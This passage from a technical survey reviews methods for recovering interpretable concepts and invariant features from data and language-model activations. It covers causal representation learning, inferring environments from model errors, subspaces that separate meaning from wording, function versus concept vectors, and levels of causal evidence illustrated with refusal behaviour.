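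Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies but simulated the answers from the known gender and occupation, so that both assumptions held. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the MCC was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for a version trained to reconstruct the input and predict the class but without single-coordinate shifts. On Qwen-7B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.69. The test had a known ground truth, but the researchers designed the behaviour themselves rather than observing it in the language model.

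In the same test, the two features of an ordinary SAE that best predicted the behaviour had an MCC of 0.51. This may be partly because SAE features are too fine-grained. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which an SAE could split "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also tried picking the best SAE feature for each true concept, which requires the labels. This raised the SAE's score on a separate measure, of whether each feature captures only one concept, from 0.49 to 0.76, still below the method's 0.86. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs because their training doesn't involve the behaviour.

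To study real behaviour, Goyal and colleagues sorted prompts into three classes by how likely Llama-3.1-8B was to refuse them, and learned two coordinates. Harmful, harmless and merely harmful-sounding prompts formed groups that differed along one coordinate at a time, and they interpret the two coordinates as harmfulness and topic. There is no ground truth to check this against. The training objective rewards differences along a single coordinate, so the pattern is partly a product of the method.

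### Filtered datasets as environments

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, again use separate environments but don't try to recover every latent factor. They define a concept as one or more linear measurements of the latent vector. All items with the same value of the concept then lie in an affine subspace, a flat surface such as a plane that need not pass through the origin. An environment is a dataset filtered by one or more concepts, such as pictures of dark red objects. The filter adds Gaussian noise to each item's measured value and keeps the items whose noisy value equals a target value.

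Take film reviews with a sentiment u, and suppose that the noise has variance 1. One dataset keeps reviews whose noisy rating is 2, and another keeps those whose noisy rating is 4. The filters multiply the original density of reviews by factors proportional to exp(−(2 − u)²/2) and exp(−(4 − u)²/2), so the log-odds that a given review comes from the second dataset are

−(4 − u)²/2 + (2 − u)²/2 + constant = 2u + constant.

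The original distribution and the squares of u both cancel, however complicated the distribution is. A classifier that learns to tell the two datasets apart therefore measures sentiment, up to scale and shift. This works even if the mixing function is highly nonlinear, as long as it is differentiable and invertible.

Rajendran and colleagues extend this to n concepts and prove that n + 2 environments are typically enough, including the unfiltered data. The target values must vary, and for any two concepts, some environment must filter by the first and not the second. The number of environments needed doesn't depend on how many other factors there are. With 5 concepts and 1,000 latent factors, 7 environments are enough, whereas most earlier results would need about 1,000. But the theorem identifies only the concepts and leaves everything else about the data undetermined.

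They tested this on artificial data, where the true concepts are known, using two to four concepts and up to eight latent factors. The average correlation with the true concepts was 0.86–0.98. Their experiment with a language model is a much less direct test. They assume that LLaMA-7B already represents truthfulness linearly and take the differences between its activations for true and false answers to the same question. They then steer the model with a weighted average of these differences, giving more weight to questions similar to the current one.

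Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for an existing method that uses the plain average. The steering also raised the model's average prediction loss more, from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the plain average. The accuracy gain is only indirect evidence of recovering the concept, because a direction that mixes truthfulness with, say, caution could raise accuracy too. The experiment doesn't use the n + 2 environments, so it doesn't test the theorem.

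### Three styles of story

Some methods also try to recover the causal relations between concepts. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CREATOR, an algorithm that assumes each concept is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise. It also assumes that the causal graph and the mixing function are the same in every environment, while the strength of the causal links and the noise may vary. Environments can differ in several concepts at once, which makes the method suitable for natural differences between texts.

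CREATOR first searches for a combination of coordinates that, in every environment, is independent of the residuals from regressing the data on it. Because at most one noise term may be Gaussian, only a concept without causes passes this test. The algorithm removes that concept's influence and repeats the search, which gives a causal order. It then deletes arrows that the variation between environments doesn't support, and separates the concepts as far as possible. With d concepts, data from at least d sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the causal graph, but a concept may remain blended with some of its direct causes, as in the previous section.

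On simulated data with two to seven concepts, where the true graph and concepts are known, CREATOR recovered both better than LiNGCReL, an earlier method with stricter assumptions about noise. Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write stories in three styles: news, fairy tales and plain text. They fed the stories to six other language models and used the last hidden states as data, treating each style as an environment. They meant the concepts to be a story's background, condition and ending, and they expected from common sense that the background would influence the other two and the condition would influence the ending.

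CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models, and LiNGCReL found 8. This is a weak test because the expected graph contains every arrow that the order of the three parts allows, so a method that got the order right and never deleted an arrow would score perfectly. The true concepts are unknown, so Chen and colleagues used keywords from the story-writing models as a proxy to identify the recovered features. For this graph, the theorem guarantees that only the background is recovered unmixed with other concepts. The recovered condition may contain some of the background, and the recovered ending may contain some of both. Treating a hidden state as a blend of just three concepts is also a strong simplification, and Chen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

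### Earlier tokens as a source of variation

The methods so far use one activation per text, or one difference per pair. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the sequence of activations across tokens. In its model, the value of a concept at one token is a weighted sum of concepts at earlier tokens, other concepts at the same token, and independent noise. For example, "appeals" in a court document makes "affirmed" more likely later, while the concepts for a month and a full date are active at the same token.

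Earlier tokens serve as the environments here, because different values of earlier concepts produce different distributions of later concepts. If this variation is rich enough and the links between concepts are sparse, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale. Sparse means that no concept has a neighbour in the dependency network that is linked to all of that concept's other neighbours. The learner must also find the network with the fewest links among those that fit the data. Identifying the causal graph as well requires that any two concepts linked at the same token have different causes at earlier tokens.

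The learner is a linear autoencoder with penalties on the estimated noise and on the links. The noise penalty assumes a Laplace distribution because Gaussian noise would look the same after a rotation. The method is fast enough to use on activations because it is entirely linear. On synthetic data with known ground truth, its MCC stayed at about 0.9 from 128 to 1,024 dimensions. One earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another failed above 16.

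For text, Song and colleagues checked whether the method finds expected relations, such as the one between "appeals" and "affirmed". Their score divides the coefficient of the expected relation by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. On legal text, their method scored 19.95 and an ordinary SAE followed by a regression scored 0.54. On emails, the scores were 2.66 and 0.74. This score is also a proxy, and it favours their method because the penalty on links pushes most other coefficients towards zero, which raises the score even if the expected relation is no stronger.

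They also trained the method on activations from Pythia-160m, a small model whose activations have 768 numbers. Most of their examples come from a version with 3,072 features, although the theorem requires an invertible mixing function and so covers at most 768 features. The relations it found are plausible, such as one from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them, but they can't be checked against the model's true concepts because nobody knows what those are.

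On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the method did about as well as ordinary SAEs. It scored 0.67 on a test of how well a few features predict known properties of a text, while two common kinds of SAE scored 0.66 and 0.71. Song and colleagues hadn't expected it to do better, because the benchmark doesn't measure relations between concepts.

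## Choosing environments that expose spurious correlations

Most of the methods so far take their environments as given, and they miss any shortcut that is equally strong in every environment. They can also discard a useful feature. Suppose a word signals praise in 90% of the film reviews that contain it and 70% of the book reviews. The word is useful for both, but invariant risk minimization (IRM) discards it because the strength of its link to praise varies.

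How much the spurious correlation varies between environments, and in which direction, also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses coloured digits in three environments, where the correlation between colour and label is +90%, +80% and −90%. Standard methods score well in the first two environments and badly in the reversed one. Adding an environment at +70% leaves a wide gap between the worst and the typical accuracy, but adding one at −80% makes the gap much smaller. The second result is unsurprising, since the training data then contains a reversal much like the one in the test.

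### Where environments come from

Researchers obtain environments in four main ways:

- **Recorded sources**, such as websites, years or hospitals. These are cheap, but nobody chose them to expose a particular shortcut. *Spawrious* (2023) gives the example of a satellite-image benchmark whose test images are several years newer than the training images but don't reverse the spurious correlations in them.
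- **Deliberate interventions**, such as switching off genes or pasting an animal onto a new background. The researcher knows what changed, but can only vary features that they have thought of.
- **Generated rewrites**, in which a language model changes a text's style or removes a suspect pattern. The rewrite may change other things too, including the correct label.
- **Inference from an ordinary model's errors**, which needs no record of where the data came from.

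### Splitting data by a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the observation that ordinary training often learns the shortcut. The model's mistakes then show where the shortcut fails. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model and freeze it.
2. Give each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make IRM's penalty on the frozen model as large as possible.
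3. Train a new model with an invariance method on the two inferred environments.

"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" proves that if the frozen model uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts the examples whose shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the coloured digits, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images. After this split, it matches in 100% of one environment and 0% of the other, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. The digit's shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both new environments.

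EIIL scored 68.4% on the reversed test digits, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ordinary training. Creager and colleagues also tested EIIL on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird's habitat. For the third step they used group DRO, which minimizes the error of the worst group instead of the average error. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% when group DRO used the true groups.

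However, EIIL fails when the ordinary model doesn't rely on the shortcut. Suppose only 5% of the digit labels are wrong, so that shape matches the label 95% of the time and colour 85%. Ordinary training now learns shape, and the ideal split separates the images by whether shape matches the label. Shape then looks completely unstable, while colour matches 85% of the labels in both environments, so it looks invariant. In the experiments, EIIL failed when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, although ordinary training did well.

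### XRM

A large network can eventually memorize the exceptions to a shortcut, after which its training errors no longer help identify them. Earlier methods therefore limit the first model, for example by stopping its training early. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) shows how sensitive the results are to the stopping point. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group peaks at 79% with the best stopping point and drops to 68% without early stopping. Finding that point requires validation data with human-annotated groups, which these methods were supposed to avoid. Without such annotations, EIIL scores 64.5% on Waterbirds, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%.

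Their alternative, XRM, uses two networks and judges each example by the network that didn't train on it:

1. Split the training data at random into halves, and train one network on each.
2. During training, let each network predict the examples in the other's half. With two classes, a prediction made with probability p replaces the example's current label with probability 2p − 1. A 90% confident mistake therefore has an 80% chance of changing the label, and a 50% guess has none.
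3. Among the possible training settings, choose those that end with the most changed labels.
4. Put an example in the second environment if either network gets its original label wrong.

The changed labels make the networks rely more and more on the shortcut, so the exceptions are easier to identify. Pezeshki and colleagues then apply group DRO to each combination of label and inferred environment. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.4% across two image datasets and two text datasets, compared with about 80.5% with human annotations and about 68% with neither inferred environments nor human annotations.

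Most of the gain came from the image datasets. On the two text datasets, XRM with group DRO scored 72.1% and 72.2%, while ordinary training scored 72.0% and 74.0% when its settings were chosen with annotated validation data. XRM is still useful when there are no annotations, but these results don't show that it beats carefully tuned ordinary training on text.

XRM can work without environment labels because it assumes that a network learns the shortcut fastest. Pezeshki and colleagues test this assumption on four versions of the coloured digits. Colour is easier to learn than shape in all four, and the feature that isn't invariant matches the label only 10% of the time in the test data.

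| Invariant feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, XRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% |

The first two rows have indistinguishable pooled training data, as do the last two, but the correct feature differs within each pair. No algorithm that uses only the pooled data can be right for both rows in a pair.

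Splitting data into environments by a model's errors violates a condition of invariant causal prediction, which requires that the environment not be an effect of the label. Any feature that sometimes fails to predict the label can be made to look unstable by putting the examples it predicts correctly in one environment and the rest in another. Environments inferred this way can help in training, but they aren't evidence that the feature's relationship to the label varies in the real world.

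*ZIN* (2022) instead infers environments from additional information about each example, such as its date or location. It uses this information to find the split that makes the invariance penalty largest, and learns the invariant model at the same time. This narrows the possible splits, but someone must still choose information related to changes in the shortcut and not to changes in the feature they want to keep.

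### How many environments and how much data

Researchers who can design the environments may need only a few. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) studies latent factors that combine linearly, without measurement noise, into the observed data. Intervening on one factor at a time requires a number of environments proportional to d, the number of factors. If each environment instead fixes several factors at constant values, a number proportional to log d is enough, even if the learner doesn't know which factors were fixed.

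Four environments can separate six factors if each factor is fixed in a different pair of environments. For example, a factor fixed in environments 1 and 2 varies in 3 and 4, while every other factor is constant in at least one of 3 and 4. The data from each environment spans only the directions of the factors that vary there, so the only direction shared by environments 3 and 4 is that of the chosen factor. By the same counting, 12 environments can separate up to 924 factors, enough for the 768 numbers in the book-review representations even if each were a separate factor.

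Lee and colleagues also need data without interventions. To recover the causal graph, they need this data at two noise settings, with a different ratio of noise variances for each factor. Their bound on the typical error in a factor's direction is proportional to

√(r log(pn) / n),

where n is the total number of examples, p the number of measurements and r the largest number of factors that vary in any intervention environment. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data. The only earlier bound they know of for this kind of problem, which covers interventions on one factor at a time, implies sixteen times as much.

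These results are theoretical, and the interventions they require suit genetics better than text. Biologists can switch off several genes at once, but with 12 environments and hundreds of concepts, each environment would have to hold about half of the concepts exactly constant, and no collection of natural texts does that. We also can't use the result to work out how many recorded environments IRM needs, because recorded environments seldom hold any factor constant.

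### When the environment affects the label

Another response is to stop looking for invariance. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) point out that hospitals may use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia. The same patient could then get different labels at different hospitals, so in general no representation of the X-ray makes the label independent of the hospital.

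A simplified version of their simulation shows what discarding information can cost. Let e measure how specialized a hospital is, with variance 1 across hospitals. Specialized hospitals see sicker patients, have better scanners and give higher severity scores:

- Sickness: c = e + noise
- Scanner quality, visible in the image: s = e + noise
- Severity score: y = c + e + noise

All the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The table gives the average squared error first in new hospitals that resemble the training hospitals, then in new hospitals where the link between specialization and scanner quality is reversed.

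| Prediction | Similar hospitals | Scanner link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| c | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5c | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1.33c + 0.33s | 1.33 | 2.22 |

Scanner quality doesn't cause the score, but it helps predict it because it indicates what kind of hospital the image came from. Discarding scanner quality lowers accuracy if new hospitals come from the same population as the old ones, but is safer if its link to the score may reverse. Slavutsky and Blei therefore differ from invariance methods largely in their goal. They want good average predictions over similar environments, while IRM is designed to keep error low in the worst case.

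The model adds a random offset for each environment to a shared prediction. To predict for a new environment, it averages over the possible offsets. It beat ordinary training and IRM in every experiment, including those on digits, molecules and tumour images from several hospitals.

However, the model assumes that the offset is independent of the inputs, which is false in the example above. With many patients per hospital, the offsets could absorb the differences between hospitals and leave a shared prediction close to c, the worst rule in the table for similar hospitals. The molecule results are also less impressive than they look. On one of the four tasks, the model's accuracy was 82.8% with no variation between runs, as it would be if the model always chose the more common class. If 82.8% of the molecules are in that class, assigning it a probability of 0.828 for every molecule gives an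 average squared error of 0.142, slightly lower than the model's 0.149.

### Which changes count

Lopez-Paz traces the problem of choosing environments to the philosophy of science. Robert Nozick defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations, but this definition doesn't specify which transformations are admissible. In classical mechanics, an object's length is the same for all observers. Relativity uses different transformations between moving observers, under which length changes and only a particular combination of distance and time stays the same. Similarly, a new environment can show that a feature is less stable than it seemed.

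Nozick concluded that nobody can know the admissible transformations in advance. Scientists revise their lists of transformations and facts together, because discoveries about one change the other. James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, holds that a claim that a relation is invariant is incomplete unless it specifies under which changes. Federica Russo, who studies invariance tests in social science, finds no general method for dividing a population into environments.

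Lopez-Paz treats each training environment as one admissible transformation. The four versions of the coloured digits show that someone has to decide whether colour or shape is allowed to vary, because the pooled data don't determine it. He describes XRM as an exception to the usual practice of leaving such choices to people, but anyone who uses XRM is still choosing to treat whatever a network learns fastest as the thing that may vary.

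### Checking a partition

The simplest check is to measure how often the suspected shortcut matches the label in each environment. With 100 examples per environment, a difference between 80% and 90% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 examples, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. The same measurement is useful for features the classifier should use, because an invariance method may discard them if their correlation with the label also varies across environments.

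One can test whether the environment still helps predict the label by training two classifiers, one on the features the method kept and the other on those features plus the environment's identity. If the second is clearly better on held-out examples from the same environments, then either the environment affects the label directly or the kept features are incomplete.

When environments are inferred, the first model also needs checking. Creager and colleagues suggest using validation data with the kind of shift expected later, and choosing a first model that does much worse on it than on the training data. Looking at the examples in each inferred group also helps. When Pezeshki and colleagues applied XRM to a standard image collection without environment labels, one group contained typical planes against blue skies and deer on green landscapes, and the other contained less typical pictures.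 This suggested that background colour was a shortcut.

A researcher can also leave one environment out of training and test both ordinary training and the invariance method on it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) made this kind of comparison using artificial shifts in medical data. The invariance methods significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the spurious correlation was so strong that ordinary training did worse than chance after the correlation reversed. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained on data without the spurious feature. If ordinary training does well on the omitted environment, either the model hasn't learned a shortcut or the environment doesn't expose the one it learned.

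## Separating meaning from wording across prompts

Researchers can create a new environment for a language model by rewording a prompt. "What is the official language of France?" and "Identify the language that serves as the official one in France" should get the same answer, so the difference between their activations is mostly nuisance variation. Researchers already know which feature varied because they changed the wording and kept the meaning. They also need prompts with different meanings, to rule out directions along which the activations never change.

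Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compare the two kinds of change. Their method handles one anchor prompt and one layer at a time:

1. Compute the activation at the last token of the anchor, of several paraphrases, and of several prompts with a different meaning.
2. Subtract the anchor's activation from each of the others.
3. Multiply each paraphrase difference by its own transpose and average the resulting matrices. This gives S_sp, which contains the average squared movement in every direction when only the wording changes. The same calculation for the prompts with a different meaning gives S_sc.
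4. Solve S_sc v = λ(S_sp + εI)v, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.
5. Keep the k directions with the largest λ, and project the activation onto them.

The projection is the invariant component of the activation, and the remainder is the nuisance component. Ignoring the small ε, λ is how much the activation moves along v when the meaning changes, divided by how much it moves along v when only the wording changes.

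### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and S_sp and S_sc are the diagonal matrices diag(16, 1) and diag(18, 9).

| Coordinate | Movement, wording changes | Movement, meaning changes | Ratio λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 9 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variation. Applied to S_sc, it would choose the first coordinate because 18 is more than 9. But paraphrases move that coordinate almost as much as changes of meaning do, so maximizing the ratio selects the second. Keeping only the second coordinate removes 16 of the 17 units of movement due to rewording, but also 18 of the 27 units due to changes of meaning.

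A related method, contrastive PCA, uses the difference S_sc − αS_sp. Here it would select the first coordinate if α is below 0.6 and the second if α is above 0.6, so the user has to pick a good α. The ratio has no such parameter and doesn't depend on the units. Measuring the first coordinate on a scale ten times finer multiplies both 16 and 18 by 100, which leaves the ratio at 1.1.

### Ten paraphrases and 4,096 dimensions

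Dasgupta and colleagues built 1,400 groups of prompts in 13 subject areas, for a total of 57,400 prompts. Each group has an anchor prompt, 20 paraphrases of it, 10 prompts that change a detail (asking for the currency of France instead of its language) and 10 that change the topic (asking for the longest river in South America). They tested nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using half the variants in each group to find the directions and the other half to evaluate them.

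Each subspace therefore comes from ten paraphrases and ten changes of meaning, while an activation in most of these models has 4,096 numbers. One problem is that S_sc can have at most ten non-zero values of λ, because it is an average of ten such products. Most of the experiments keep k = 32 directions, so at least 22 of them have λ = 0, and the equation doesn't determine which ones.

The other problem is that ten paraphrases show no movement in most of the 4,096 dimensions. In those directions the denominator is just ε, for which the paper suggests a value such as 10⁻⁴. Suppose the worked example had a third coordinate that changes of meaning moved by only 0.01 and the ten paraphrases happened not to move at all. Its ratio would be 0.01/0.0001 = 100, compared with 9 for the second coordinate. A high λ can thus mean that paraphrases never move a direction, or only that these ten didn't, and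 the held-out paraphrases are needed to tell which.

### How much of the difference between topics the subspace contains

One test takes the difference between the average activations of two groups, such as cats and France, and measures how much of its squared length lies outside the invariant subspace. For three representative groups, the share was 1.1–2.3% across the nine models. In a layer-by-layer comparison on five model families, it was 0.1–1.4% after the embedding layer, compared with 26–73% for a PCA subspace of the same size. Contrastive PCA came much closer to the ratio method. At five layers of a Llama model, it left 1.5–6.9% outside, compared with 0.3–0.9% for the ratio method.

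Dasgupta and colleagues didn't report results for random subspaces of equal size in this test; they reported a random projection only in their comparison of different models. But chance can't explain the result, because 32 random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, 32/4,096 = 0.8% of a vector's squared length and leave 99.2% outside.

The large gap to PCA is harder to explain. If both methods used one group's 21 discovery sentences, then 32 principal components can span every difference among those sentences. The directions with non-zero λ are combinations of the same differences, so they can't contain any part of a vector that PCA misses. The advantage must then come from the directions with λ = 0, which the method doesn't choose based on meaning, or from some difference in how the two subspaces were fitted. Either way, the low percentages are weak evidence that the method works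 because it contrasts meaning with wording.

### Swapping components between prompts

The more informative test intervenes on the model. Dasgupta and colleagues took the activation at the last token of an anchor prompt and replaced one component with the same component from another prompt, the donor. They then ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The table gives the range of this divergence across the nine models, averaged over the four layers with the largest λ. The last row covers three groups.

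| Donor | Invariant component swapped | Nuisance component swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Different meaning, same group | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Different group | 0.97–0.99 | 0.01–0.11 |

Swapping the invariant component has eight to ten times as much effect when the donor has a different meaning as when it is a paraphrase. We would expect this if the component carries meaning. Swapping the nuisance component has about the same effect in both cases, although, oddly, a nuisance component from an unrelated group changes the output less than one from a paraphrase.

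This test also lacks a random subspace of equal dimension as a baseline, but that baseline would be easy to beat, because swapping it would replace less than 1% of the difference between two activations. A control that changes the activation by the same amount would be more useful. The invariant subspace contains about 98–99% of the average difference between two groups, so swapping it replaces nearly everything that distinguishes the donor's last token from the anchor's, and the output would change a lot whatever the subspace represents. Within a group, the method selects directions that vary more with meaning than with wording, so donors with a different meaning also tend to change the activation more. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the size of the change from that of its direction.

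The results were almost the same with 1, 10 or 32 directions. A single direction gives only one number per prompt, and it would be surprising if that were enough to distinguish questions about the currency, capital and national flower of France. So the effect may partly come from a broad change in the state of the last token.

### Why the nuisance component still carries meaning

Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that their nuisance component isn't free of meaning. They blame small samples, curvature in the space of activations and imperfect variants. But it can happen without any of these. Suppose s is the meaning of a prompt and t its wording, and the activation is

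z = s·(1, 1) + t·(1, 0) = (s + t, s).

The method correctly keeps the second coordinate, which depends only on meaning. This leaves the first coordinate, s + t, which contains both meaning and wording. The remainder would be free of meaning only if the directions for meaning and wording were perpendicular, which is not guaranteed. Swapping the nuisance component also creates a mismatch, because the first coordinate then contains the donor's meaning and the second contains the anchor's. There may be no real prompt that produces such an activation, so the model's response to it is hard to interpret.

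Another limit is that each subspace belongs to a single anchor. The held-out sentences are new variants of that anchor, so the study doesn't show that directions found for questions about France work for questions about bread. Dasgupta and colleagues say they don't claim a universal projection. Anyone using the method on a new prompt would first have to write a set of variants for it. The sentences are also synthetic, and the method hasn't yet been tested on natural, multilingual or long texts.

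The variants may also make the task too easy. Many paraphrases keep the anchor's key words, such as "language" and "France", while changes of detail replace one of them, so a direction that tracks key words could be mistaken for one that tracks meaning. An additional test partly addresses this with 200 reasoning problems, some of which keep the names and change only the order of events, so that Aisha finishes after Ben instead of before him. Averaged over the models, swapping the invariant component changed the output by 0.35–0.39, compared with 0.06–0.08 for the nuisance component. But other problems replace a key word, such as "Canada" with "France", so the average doesn't rule out that the invariant component tracks key words.

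### Function vectors and concept vectors

A component can be stable without being what the model relies on. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) examines this for tasks that a model infers from examples in its prompt. For instance, after "hot → cold, big → small", a language model will usually complete "clean →" with "dirty". Earlier work found that a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, cause this behaviour. The sum of their outputs is called a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model do the same task. Many researchers therefore assumed that a function vector represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite".

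Opiełka and colleagues used seven tasks, including opposites, synonyms, plurals and translation. They wrote each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. With 50 prompts for each combination, this gave 1,050 prompts, which they ran through two Llama and two Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked the attention heads in two ways:

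- **By effect on the answer.** They scrambled the examples in a prompt so that these no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The highest-ranked heads form the function vector.
- **By stability.** They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts and tested whether the outputs were more similar when the two prompts shared a task, whatever their format. The highest-ranked heads form what they call a concept vector.

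The heads with the most effect are not the most stable ones. In each of the four models, the rankings by effect and by stability had no heads in common among the top five, and at most four among the top 20. Chance alone would usually give no overlap among the top five, and the longer lists overlap more than chance predicts. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, 28 heads appear in both top-100 lists, whereas chance would give about ten.

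In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same kind of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across tasks, while those for the same task in open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly perpendicular. They stayed nearly perpendicular when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so the form of the answer isn't the reason. Concept vectors grouped mainly by task, but their average similarity of 0.55 within the same kind of format suggests that they retain some information about format.

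### Steering with the two vectors

To compare the effects of function vectors and concept vectors, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that give three examples of one task, then two of English-to-French translation. An unsteered model tends to continue translating. They then added a function vector or a concept vector for the first task to the activation at the last token.

The table shows one example from Llama 3.1 70B, where the task is to give the opposite of "salty". Without steering, the model assigns a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The entries are the largest increases in probability under steering, in percentage points.

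| Format the vector comes from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector works best when the formats match. The function vector from French prompts promotes the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts promotes the bracket that starts an answer such as "(b)". The concept vector promotes "sweet" in all three cases. This example is favourable because Opiełka and colleagues chose the steering strength and number of heads using prompts about opposites. Across all tasks, function vectors usually had more effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had more consistent effects when the formats differed.

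Concept vectors seem to be independent of language too. In prompts that mixed Spanish opposites with translation into English, a concept vector from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish opposite. The vector apparently strengthens the task while the prompt determines the language.

However, concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the task. They could strengthen a task that the prompt already suggested, but they couldn't introduce one. Nor did their heads rank highly when Opiełka and colleagues copied head outputs from one format into prompts of another. In all six combinations, the five most influential heads included between one and four function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. (Two of these results say little, because nothing copied from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts raised the right answer's probability by more than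 0.02.)

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads might detect the task while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads might be a backup that the model normally doesn't need. Replacing one head at a time can't rule out either explanation, because a head may matter only in combination with others.

Methods that look for invariant features by selecting the most stable ones may therefore describe the task well but miss the components that produce the answer. This doesn't contradict the swapping experiments of Dasgupta and colleagues, because they replaced part of the whole activation, to which every earlier head contributes, and varied the wording much less than switching to multiple choice does.

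### Why a readable direction may have little effect

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain how activations can contain information about a concept in a direction that barely affects the output. They represent a concept by the tokens that express it. Let r be 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, and let Jv be the change in the model's scores for each token after a small step v in activation space. The change in the concept's probability is then approximately

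σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv),

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are:

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv): how much the step changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness**, σ(r): how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. If that probability is P, this factor equals √(P(1 − P)).
- **Alignment**, Corr(r, Jv): whether the step raises the scores of the right tokens.

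If "sweet" has probability P, a step that raises only its score increases P at a rate of P(1 − P), which is about 0.02 when P is 2% and 0.25 when P is 50%. The same step therefore has about 13 times as much effect when the word is already likely. This may partly explain why concept vectors need a prompt that already suggests the task.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering along a concept's direction suppressed that concept. The best direction for a concept also depended on the text. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Small samples may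 therefore not be the only reason Dasgupta and colleagues need a separate subspace for each anchor.

Shafran and Geva also compared concept directions with random directions of the same length, a kind of control the swapping experiments lacked. Subtracting the average activation of neutral texts from that of texts expressing the concept gave directions with 90% more capacity than random ones. Linear probes gave directions with 38% more, so a random direction had over half the capacity of either kind. When the probes were restricted to high-capacity directions, the median steering score rose by 17–118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns helps it detect a concept but hardly affects the model's output.

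### What correlations, interventions and counterfactuals support

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about the inside of language models, distinguishes three levels of evidence taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates them with a model's refusal of harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around such refusals.

| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
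|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Do activations at this layer predict refusal? | One can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one successful jailbreak, which change to the activations would have made the model refuse? | That change would have caused a refusal in this case | The same change works on other prompts |

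Showing that activations predict a behavior doesn't establish that they cause it. For example, an earlier layer may detect alarming words and pass this information along two routes, one leading to the activations under study and the other to the refusal. The activations would then predict refusal perfectly, but replacing them wouldn't affect whether the model refuses.

An intervention rules out this explanation but not others. If replacing some activations makes the model refuse, the new activations are sufficient to cause a refusal, but the model may have other ways to produce one. A direction that induces refusal may also mix several concepts, a problem that sparse shift autoencoders are designed to avoid.

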